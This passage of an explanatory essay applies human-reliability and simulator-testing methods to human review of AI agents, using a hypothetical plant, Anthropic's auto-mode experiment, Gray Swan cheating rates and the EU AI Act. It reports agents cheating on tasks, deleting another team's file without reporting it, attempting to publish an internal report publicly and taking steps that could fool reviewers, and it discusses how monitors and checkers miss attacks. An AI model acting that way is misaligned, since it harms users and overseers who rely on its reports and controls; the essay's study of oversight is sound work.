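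It is unclear whether the FAA met that target. The trade body's reading list of 22 December 2025 still included the existing circular on reaction times. In August 2026, *FAA Updates Cockpit-Control Guidance for Touchscreens, Voice Commands* (Ryan, 2026) described draft guidance on how pilots work the controls. The FAA may also be short of evidence for new guidance. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* reports that the US transport department thinks the agency lacks quantifiable data on how pilots react to abnormal situations.

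### Choosing the participants

Test pilots are convenient participants because manufacturers already employ them. But they are experts at dealing with failures, and Cardosi and colleagues warn that they are not the best guide to how ordinary pilots will behave. In a study of 16 pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator, summarised in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Managing the Unexpected*, airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to unreliable airspeed readings, one of the problems the MAX crews faced.

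GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) recommends airline pilots as the first choice for a final certification test, followed by the manufacturer's customer-support pilots and then production test pilots, preferably with airline experience. Development test pilots come last. It suggests roughly the reverse order early in a project, when engineers want detailed criticism of an unfinished design. Participants should include pilots near the minimum flying hours as well as pilots with more than 3,000. Nobody who helped design the system or write the test should take part.

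The same guidance says participants need enough training beforehand that lack of training doesn't cause the problems found in the test. This makes sense for finding faults in a display, but it also makes performance look better than it will be in real use. If airlines will give their pilots an hour on a tablet computer, test pilots who have had a day in the simulator do not represent them. A designer who wants a number for a risk assessment should give participants the training that real users will get.

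Whether to include foreign pilots is also disputed. Under the 2020 Act, evaluations are expected to use pilots from the airlines, both American and foreign, that will fly the aircraft. FAA staff who spoke to Cardosi and colleagues welcomed American airline pilots but objected that foreign pilots' results would be hard to interpret, because the FAA doesn't control their training and some cultures discourage people from admitting difficulty. The researchers agreed that a more varied group would need more participants. They also cited a study in which pilots who spoke English as a second language took longer to respond to malfunctions because of the technical wording in their handbooks.

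Their objection is reasonable for a test that compares two cockpits. It is much weaker for a test of whether pilots will cope with a failure, because the designer then needs to know about the variation. Neither airline in the MAX crashes was American. A manufacturer that sells worldwide but tests only native English speakers will probably underestimate the slow responses.

### How many people to test

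GAMA recommends three to five crews for a certification test, and more than three where a design is very new or complicated. According to Cardosi and colleagues, the tests that help the FAA set training requirements usually use two or three crews besides the FAA's own pilots. Groups this small can reveal problems that affect most people, such as a confusing label or a badly placed switch, but they are poor at revealing a response that is too slow one time in ten.

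If one crew in ten would respond too late, the chance that five crews all respond in time is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The designer would need to test 29 crews for a 95% chance of seeing at least one late response. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 45%.

At the hypothetical plant, the estimated chance that the operator fails to stop a fault after a warning was 14% with a clear display and 35% with a confusing one. Testing five operators would not reliably show which display was better, because all five would stop the fault about 47% of the time with the clear display and about 12% of the time with the confusing one.

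With 30 operators, the owner could accept the display if no more than seven fail. This rule would reject the clear display about 5% of the time and accept the confusing one about 12% of the time. At $2,000 a session, the trial would cost $60,000. With 0.88 faults a year, of which the alarm catches 95%, the difference between the two failure rates is worth about $175,000 a year. The trial is therefore good value if the owner is willing to change the display.

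The plant employs only about five operators, which makes testing difficult. Putting each of them through the same fault six times would produce 30 results, but the fault would surprise each operator only once. The owner would have to borrow people from similar plants or share the trial with other companies that use the same display.

Experimenters need to take some care to preserve the surprise, even with new participants. GAMA advises against dwelling on a particular alert in training, because crews will then expect that failure. It also suggests that one of the two pilots can be a confederate who knows the script and sets up the conditions for testing the other. This gives the experimenters more control, but they learn less about how two surprised people work together.

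### Deciding beforehand what counts as a failure

Someone who decides what counts after seeing the results can nearly always find a reason to excuse a bad one. FAA staff told Cardosi and colleagues that they wanted clearer rules on when a crew may try again and when to discount a pilot as an outlier. Experts had previously decided such questions by judgement, without recording their reasons. In a test of response times, a slow outlier may be the most useful participant, because the slowest people are the ones who run out of time.

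The nuclear industry tests the whole control room in a process called integrated system validation. Complete crews handle normal operation and accidents in a full-scale simulator of the finished room, and the designer states in advance which measures will determine whether the design passes. NuScale, which designs small reactors, used crew trials in a simulator to support its plan for three licensed operators to run up to 12 reactors from one control room, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved the plan. Such trials test staffing, displays and procedures together, so they can reveal when a mistake in one creates extra work in another.

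Such a trial needs to include faulty instruments as well as broken pipes. At Halden, half the crews failed to isolate a burst tube when the radiation readings were faulty. A validation that used only working readings would have given the control room a perfect score.

In aviation, GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) describes a desk exercise in which specialists list the errors a crew might make and judge how serious each would be after allowing for safeguards. If the worst outcome of an error in normal conditions is "major" or milder, they accept the design. If it is hazardous or catastrophic, they must add safeguards or show that the error cannot reasonably be expected in service. The method deliberately avoids estimating the probability of errors because GAMA considers that there is no validated way to predict it for pilots.

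This exercise can catch errors too rare to appear in a test of five crews. But Boeing also rated unwanted MCAS activation "major". If the specialists who judge severity assume the crew will notice and recover, a dangerous design will meet the limit, just as one passed the original assessment. They need test results for the recovery as well as for the error.

### What a simulator cannot show

People in a simulator know that something is likely to go wrong. Sharma and Ganuthula describe this as an inherent limitation of such studies, and choosing different participants doesn't remove it. A pilot may fly for years without a serious failure, but a participant in an experiment expects one within the hour. The participant also knows that nobody will die. The experiments on monitoring suggest that long experience of reliable automation changes how people watch it, and a simulator can't reproduce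 that experience.

Most of these differences make people look quicker and more alert than they would be at work. A failed simulator test is therefore strong evidence against a design, while a pass is weaker evidence for it. A designer who measures a median response time of 60 seconds in the simulator should treat that figure as closer to the best case at work than to the average.

Only experience in service can fill the gap, and manufacturers don't always use it well. GAMA calls service experience one of the most valuable sources of information about design weaknesses, but notes that the staff who collect it often work separately from the engineers who made the assumptions. It recommends a way to pass the findings back to those engineers. Cardosi and colleagues suggest that the FAA explore how to compile anonymous data on pilots' performance after it has approved an aircraft, though the cost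 and existing confidentiality agreements could prevent this.

The first of the three MAX flights shows how easily evidence of a problem can go unreported. The crew landed safely after the electric trim had repeatedly pushed the nose down, but the aircraft crashed on its next flight. According to the NTSB's account, the captain told an engineer after landing about a warning light and the disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes. The account doesn't list the unwanted trimming among the problems he reported. Yet the flight had in effect been the test that Boeing's simulator sessions left out. The crew needed several rounds of unwanted trimming to recognise what Boeing had assumed they would recognise readily.

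At the plant, real faults are too rare to provide much data, but the alarm sounds falsely about 438 times a year. The operator can't tell these alarms from real ones at first, so each is an unannounced test of how long someone takes to reach the gauge. The owner could log those times for almost nothing and compare the slowest with the three minutes available. False alarms don't show whether the operator would close the right valve, so the owner would still need occasional unannounced drills with a simulated fault.

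## Applying the method to human oversight of AI

Suppose the owner of the hypothetical plant gives the maintenance office's work to an AI agent. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that works on a task by taking actions itself, such as editing files, placing orders or running commands on other computers. This one orders parts, reschedules inspections and updates the software that logs the alarms. Human oversight means that people monitor an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. This plant uses the simplest form, in which a reviewer approves or rejects every action before the agent takes it.

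The owner needs the same inputs as for a pressure fault: which actions the reviewer must catch, how often they occur, what share the reviewer catches, how long a review takes and what it costs. With invented figures, the calculation goes like this:

1. The agent proposes 1,000 actions a day, and 0.8% of them, or 8, would do harm.
2. The reviewer catches 70% of these, or 5.6, so 2.4 harmful actions a day go ahead.
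3. At one minute each, the reviews take about 17 hours.
4. To keep utilisation at 70%, the owner needs 24 hours of staff time a day. That is one continuous post, which costs $500,000 a year, or about $1,370 a day.

Dividing $1,370 by 5.6 gives about $245 for each harmful action caught. If the average harmful action costs less than that to put right, the owner would lose less money by not reviewing.

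Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change | Harmful actions a day | Go ahead | Review hours a day | Cost per harmful action caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2.4 | 17 | $245 |
| 10,000 actions a day | 80 | 24 | 167 | $245 |
| 8% of actions are harmful | 80 | 24 | 17 | $24 |
| Reviewer catches 13.6% | 8 | 6.9 | 17 | $1,260 |
| Reviews take 15 seconds | 8 | 2.4 | 4 | $61 |
| Reviews take five minutes | 8 | 2.4 | 83 | $1,220 |

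In practice the inputs affect each other. A reviewer who spends 15 seconds on each action will probably catch fewer than 70% of the harmful ones. If the reviewer caught only 17.5%, each catch would cost the same as in the one-minute review, but 6.6 harmful actions a day would go ahead.

### Deciding what to catch

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two scales the company used to grade sessions with its programming agent. One measures the severity of an action. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. The other measures how explicitly the user asked for the action, because deleting a database is a mistake only if the user didn't want it deleted.

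A command can be routine in one place and harmful in another. When one of Anthropic's agents failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A reviewer who sees the command but doesn't know the site is public has no reason to object.

The plant's reviewer may not be able to rely on the agent's own account of its work. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes five cases in which the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But none of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from the logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every incident. The reviewer therefore needs to see the logs as well as the agent's summary.

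The $245 threshold also applies to the average cost of a harmful action, which a few very expensive actions can dominate. Suppose 999 harmful actions in 1,000 cost $20 each and the other costs $1 million. The average is about $1,020, so reviewing looks worthwhile. But nearly all the benefit comes from stopping the $1 million action, which occurs about once every four months, and a reviewer could catch 70% of harmful actions while missing that one. The owner should measure the catch rate for expensive mistakes separately.

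### How often agents do harm

Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of test runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

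The rates in December 2026 ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%. If each rate were the share of the plant agent's actions that did harm, the reviewer would face very different days:

| Model | Cheating rate | Harmful actions a day | Go ahead if the reviewer catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 8 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 41 | 12 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 80 | 24 |
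| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | 509 | 153 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | 628 | 188 |

These rates come from 25 test scenarios, and a maintenance office may offer fewer or different chances to cheat. They also count whole runs, which can each contain many actions. If a task takes 50 actions and a cheating agent does one harmful thing in it, a rate of 0.8% per task means one harmful action about every six days, compared with eight a day at 0.8% per action. Reviewing everything at the per-task rate would cost about $12,000 per harmful action caught. An owner who confuses the two rates could be wrong by a factor of 50.

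The choice of test matters as well. Gray Swan's 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 has a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a cheating rate of 11% for the same model on CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Some cheating also goes undetected, so UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats the rates its AI monitor found in its own tests as lower bounds. The best source for the plant would be a few weeks of the agent's own logs.

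### What reviewers catch

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users for approval by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved 97% of the requests.

That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because if only 0.8% of actions are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.2% of them. Users' settings are more informative. They started a quarter of interactive sessions with the permission checks switched off. They also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. People may review plans more carefully, but they can also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach.

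Anthropic also ran an experiment that measured the catch rate directly. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The catch rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

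The plant's reviewer would pass 50 requests in just over an hour. At a catch rate of 5%, 7.6 of the 8 harmful actions would go ahead each day, and each catch would cost about $3,400.

The testers were working in a test environment, with none of their own code at risk, and a trained reviewer with a stake in the plant may do much better. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic check. Even so, 86% of testers approved commands that were meant to be obvious. The 70% in the example is close to the best result in the engine-monitoring experiments, where people had to catch faults far more often, so an owner shouldn't assume 70% without testing it.

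### How long a review takes

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked four groups of specialists in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes to check the marks on 82 answers, or just under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches that used their judgement, such as working out where the AI was weak or concentrating on borderline cases. The study recorded how people experienced the work, and the approaches they preferred don't necessarily catch more errors.

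Reviewing only the riskier actions could still save the plant's owner time. Suppose the owner can pick out 100 actions a day that include 6 of the 8 harmful ones. At five minutes each, reviewing these takes about 8 hours instead of 17. If the longer review raises the catch rate to 90%, the reviewer catches 5.4 harmful actions, almost as many as before. The saving depends on how well the owner can sort the actions, because any harmful action that isn't picked out, like the other two here, goes ahead unreviewed.

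### Whether a person improves on the machine

In Anthropic's auto mode, a second AI system checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or outside the user's environment. In the experiment, this checker blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers rejected 6 that it allowed.

The checker and the human testers together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the checker alone. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the checker's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the checker missed. They caught only 6, so people also tended to miss the commands that the checker missed. THERP's formula for high dependence predicts roughly this result.

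At the plant, such a checker alone would let through 0.9 harmful actions a day. A reviewer as inattentive as the testers would catch one more about every three weeks, at about $30,000 per catch. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands were blocked in this experiment, so the checker's overall cost is harder to work out.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments on other tasks in a 2024 meta-analysis. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. It also tended to do worse on decisions than on creating things, and approving an action is a decision. The experiments were published between 2020 and 2023, so they involved much weaker AI than today's, but Anthropic's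 result fits this pattern.

A reviewer's skill may also decline. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel during colonoscopies. In examinations that doctors carried out without the AI, the share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% after.

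Bainbridge had no before-and-after comparison of this kind when she argued that skills fade. The study was observational, though, so differences in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain some of the fall. If the plant reviewer's catch rate fell by the same proportion, from 70% to 55%, the number of harmful actions that go ahead each day would rise from 2.4 to 3.6. The reviewer's skills are most at risk of fading if they used to do the maintenance planning themselves and now only approve it.

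### What effective oversight means

In 2025, researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields met at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, to discuss human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents their framework for judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and describes three increasingly demanding ways of doing this.

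In handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. At the plant, the agent might stop because it can't find a supplier, and a planner would finish the order. The planner has to know enough about the situation to continue safely, but doesn't have to find the problem.

Error detection requires the reviewer to notice that an output is wrong and decide whether to override it. The 70% catch rate measures this, and it depends on whether the errors are detectable at all as well as on the reviewer's ability.

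Synergy requires people to correct enough of the AI's errors, and leave enough of its good work alone, that the two together do better than either would separately. The calculation therefore has to include the reviewer's mistakes, as the expected-loss formula does. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 1% of harmless actions and each rejection costs $20 to sort out, that adds about $200 a day. The average harmful action must then cost $280, rather than $245, for the reviews to pay for themselves.

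Gaube and colleagues also argue that one person watching individual outputs is often not enough. They describe real-time oversight, in which people correct single outputs, and systemic oversight, in which people such as developers watch results over days or weeks and retrain or redesign the system. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one AI-written report while a developer checks whether the system's accuracy is drifting. A third kind, compliance oversight, enforces the law and contracts.

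The plant's reviewer could catch a wrongly cancelled inspection but might never notice that cancellations had doubled since the last software update, which someone with the monthly totals could easily see. The framework helps an owner decide who should watch for what, but the owner still has to measure catch rates and costs.

### When to take back control

An owner could let the agent work alone and have a person step in when things start to go wrong. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) calculate when that person should take over, how carefully they should check, and when they should hand control back.

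Their model assumes that an agent's errors come in clusters, because a wrong conclusion stays in the material the agent is working from and can cause further errors. In one recorded session, a programming agent looked for a file in the wrong place, and later reported that a set-up step was missing although it had already read the file containing it. In simplified form, the model is:

error rate now = baseline rate + the sum of a fading boost from each past error

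Suppose the baseline error rate is 0.1 an hour, and each error raises the rate by 0.3 an hour, an increase that then halves every hour. Just after two errors in quick succession, the rate is 0.7 an hour, seven times the baseline. After three hours without another error, it falls to about 0.18. Checking is therefore most useful soon after an error.

Yan and colleagues found some evidence that errors cluster in two sets of agent records. They fitted models with and without the history of past errors, then compared the models' predictions on data held back from the fitting. Including the history improved the predictions for both sets. But the held-back programming sessions contained only 52 errors, the labels were provisional, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory.

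They then simulated a project that either a human, with AI assistance, or an AI agent could control. The score rewards progress and quality, and subtracts operating costs, checking costs, instability and a fee for each handover. A learning program found a policy for switching control by trial and error. Higher scores, meaning those closer to zero, are better:

| Policy | AI in control at the start | Human in control at the start |
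|---|---|---|
| Approximate best with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |
| Learned, using the timing of past errors | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned, without the timing | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| AI in control throughout | −98.1 | |
| Human in control throughout | | −96.0 |

The learned policy with the timing information performed better than leaving either party in control throughout. Without that information, it performed worse than leaving the human in control, so switching doesn't always improve performance.

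The human's share of control depended heavily on how strongly errors triggered further errors and on the human's fixed cost. When the AI started in control, the human was in charge 0.9% of the time if the triggering effect was half as strong as in the standard case, 46% in the standard case, and 74% if it was 1.5 times as strong. Raising the human's fixed cost from 0.75 to 1.25 times the standard level cut the human's share from 76% to 14%. An owner would need good estimates of both before relying on the policy.

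The model's least plausible assumption is that the supervisor sees each error promptly. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands, and a supervisor who misses errors can't tell when a cluster has begun. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that delays would let errors build up and might make continuous supervision more valuable. The model also assumes that checking makes further errors less likely, and it doesn't cover emergencies that need an immediate stop.

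Claude Code has a much simpler takeover rule. If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval. The rule also uses recent trouble as a warning, without a mathematical model, but it hands control to a user who may approve almost everything.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and where it is used. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

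- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that leaves it in a safe state

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. If each person misses 30% of wrong matches, two independent people would both miss 9%. Under high dependence, they would both miss nearly 20%, so it is important that they check the match separately.

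These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 in listed areas such as recruitment, credit, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. A system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Separate rules apply to systems meant for public authorities.

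In 2022, before the Act, Ben Green published the best-known criticism of such rules, based on 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do what the policies require, and that requiring oversight makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable while shifting blame onto the overseer. He wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting the algorithm.

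One reply is that oversight can work under the right conditions. Sterz and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Faas and colleagues, argue that an overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct and the motivation to do the job properly. Johann Laux, a legal scholar who also worked on the Dagstuhl framework, proposed in 2024 that institutions should plan for incompetent or biased overseers, for example by making them justify their decisions and having groups decide.

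These replies narrow the disagreement more than they refute Green, because both sides agree that appointing an overseer isn't enough. Anthropic's testers could have rejected the command, but 86% of them didn't. Article 14 requires effective oversight, which an owner could test, but it sets no minimum catch rate. Making a reviewer aware of automation bias is also much easier than preventing the bias. Green's demand for evidence beforehand would close this gap, and the plant's owner could provide that evidence by running the kind of trial that would test an alarm display.

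### Where the comparison with a plant operator breaks down

A pressure fault usually shows up on the same gauge each time, but an AI agent can do harm in different ways, such as cancelling an inspection, leaking a password or quietly changing a test. A reviewer may therefore have a high catch rate for one kind of mistake and a very low one for another. The fault rate can also change suddenly when the model behind an agent is replaced. Gray Swan published results for two models within a week of each other in November 2026, with cheating rates of 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. The fault rate should be recalculated after each replacement, just as a plant owner would recalculate a pump's failure rate after replacing the pump.

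An AI agent's work may also be too difficult for the reviewer to judge. Bainbridge doubted that people could check a decision-maker better than themselves, and her doubt applies more strongly here than at most plants, because a subtle flaw in a thousand lines of software may cause no noticeable problems for months. An owner could start by giving the agent mostly work that is easy to check, such as software with a good set of automated tests.

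Another AI system can check the agent's output, and this difference changes the design most. Suppose a checker catches 89% of the plant agent's harmful actions, as in Anthropic's experiment, and flags 2% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 27 actions a day, of which about 7 would be harmful. A reviewer could spend five minutes on each and finish in a little over two hours. About one flagged action in four would be harmful, so the reviewer would have more reason to pay attention than someone looking for 8 harmful actions in 1,000.

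But if the reviewer can release actions that the checker has blocked, they can make the result worse:

| Arrangement | Harmful actions that go ahead each day |
|---|---|
| Reviewer checks everything, catches 70% | 2.4 |
| Checker alone | 0.9 |
| Reviewer decides on flagged actions, catches 90% | 1.6 |
| Reviewer decides on flagged actions, catches 70% | 3.0 |

In the last two rows, the reviewer helps by releasing harmless actions, which saves money if wrongly blocking them is expensive. The owner can limit the damage by not letting the reviewer release the most dangerous kinds of action. Claude Code has a version of this rule. Its checker is designed never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

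The checker can also fail. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI safety, inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions, and the checker missed 12% of them. After Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings, it missed 7%. Because these were deliberate attacks, neither figure is the miss rate for ordinary work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

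People can also review the checker's decisions. NIST, the US standards agency, used an AI tool to search test records for cheating and had people confirm each case it reported. This removes false alarms but doesn't find cheating that the tool misses. At the plant, a reviewer could look for harmful actions that the checker missed by reading 100 randomly chosen approved actions a day. Even if they recognised every harmful action they read, they would find one only about every 11 days.

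Inserting known harmful actions is much quicker. If the owner mixes 100 into the agent's requests and makes sure that none can run, the share that the checker stops will usually be within about six percentage points of its true catch rate for actions of that kind. The owner can test the reviewer in the same way, as Anthropic tested its paid testers. Whenever the agent makes a new kind of mistake, the owner should add examples of it to both tests.
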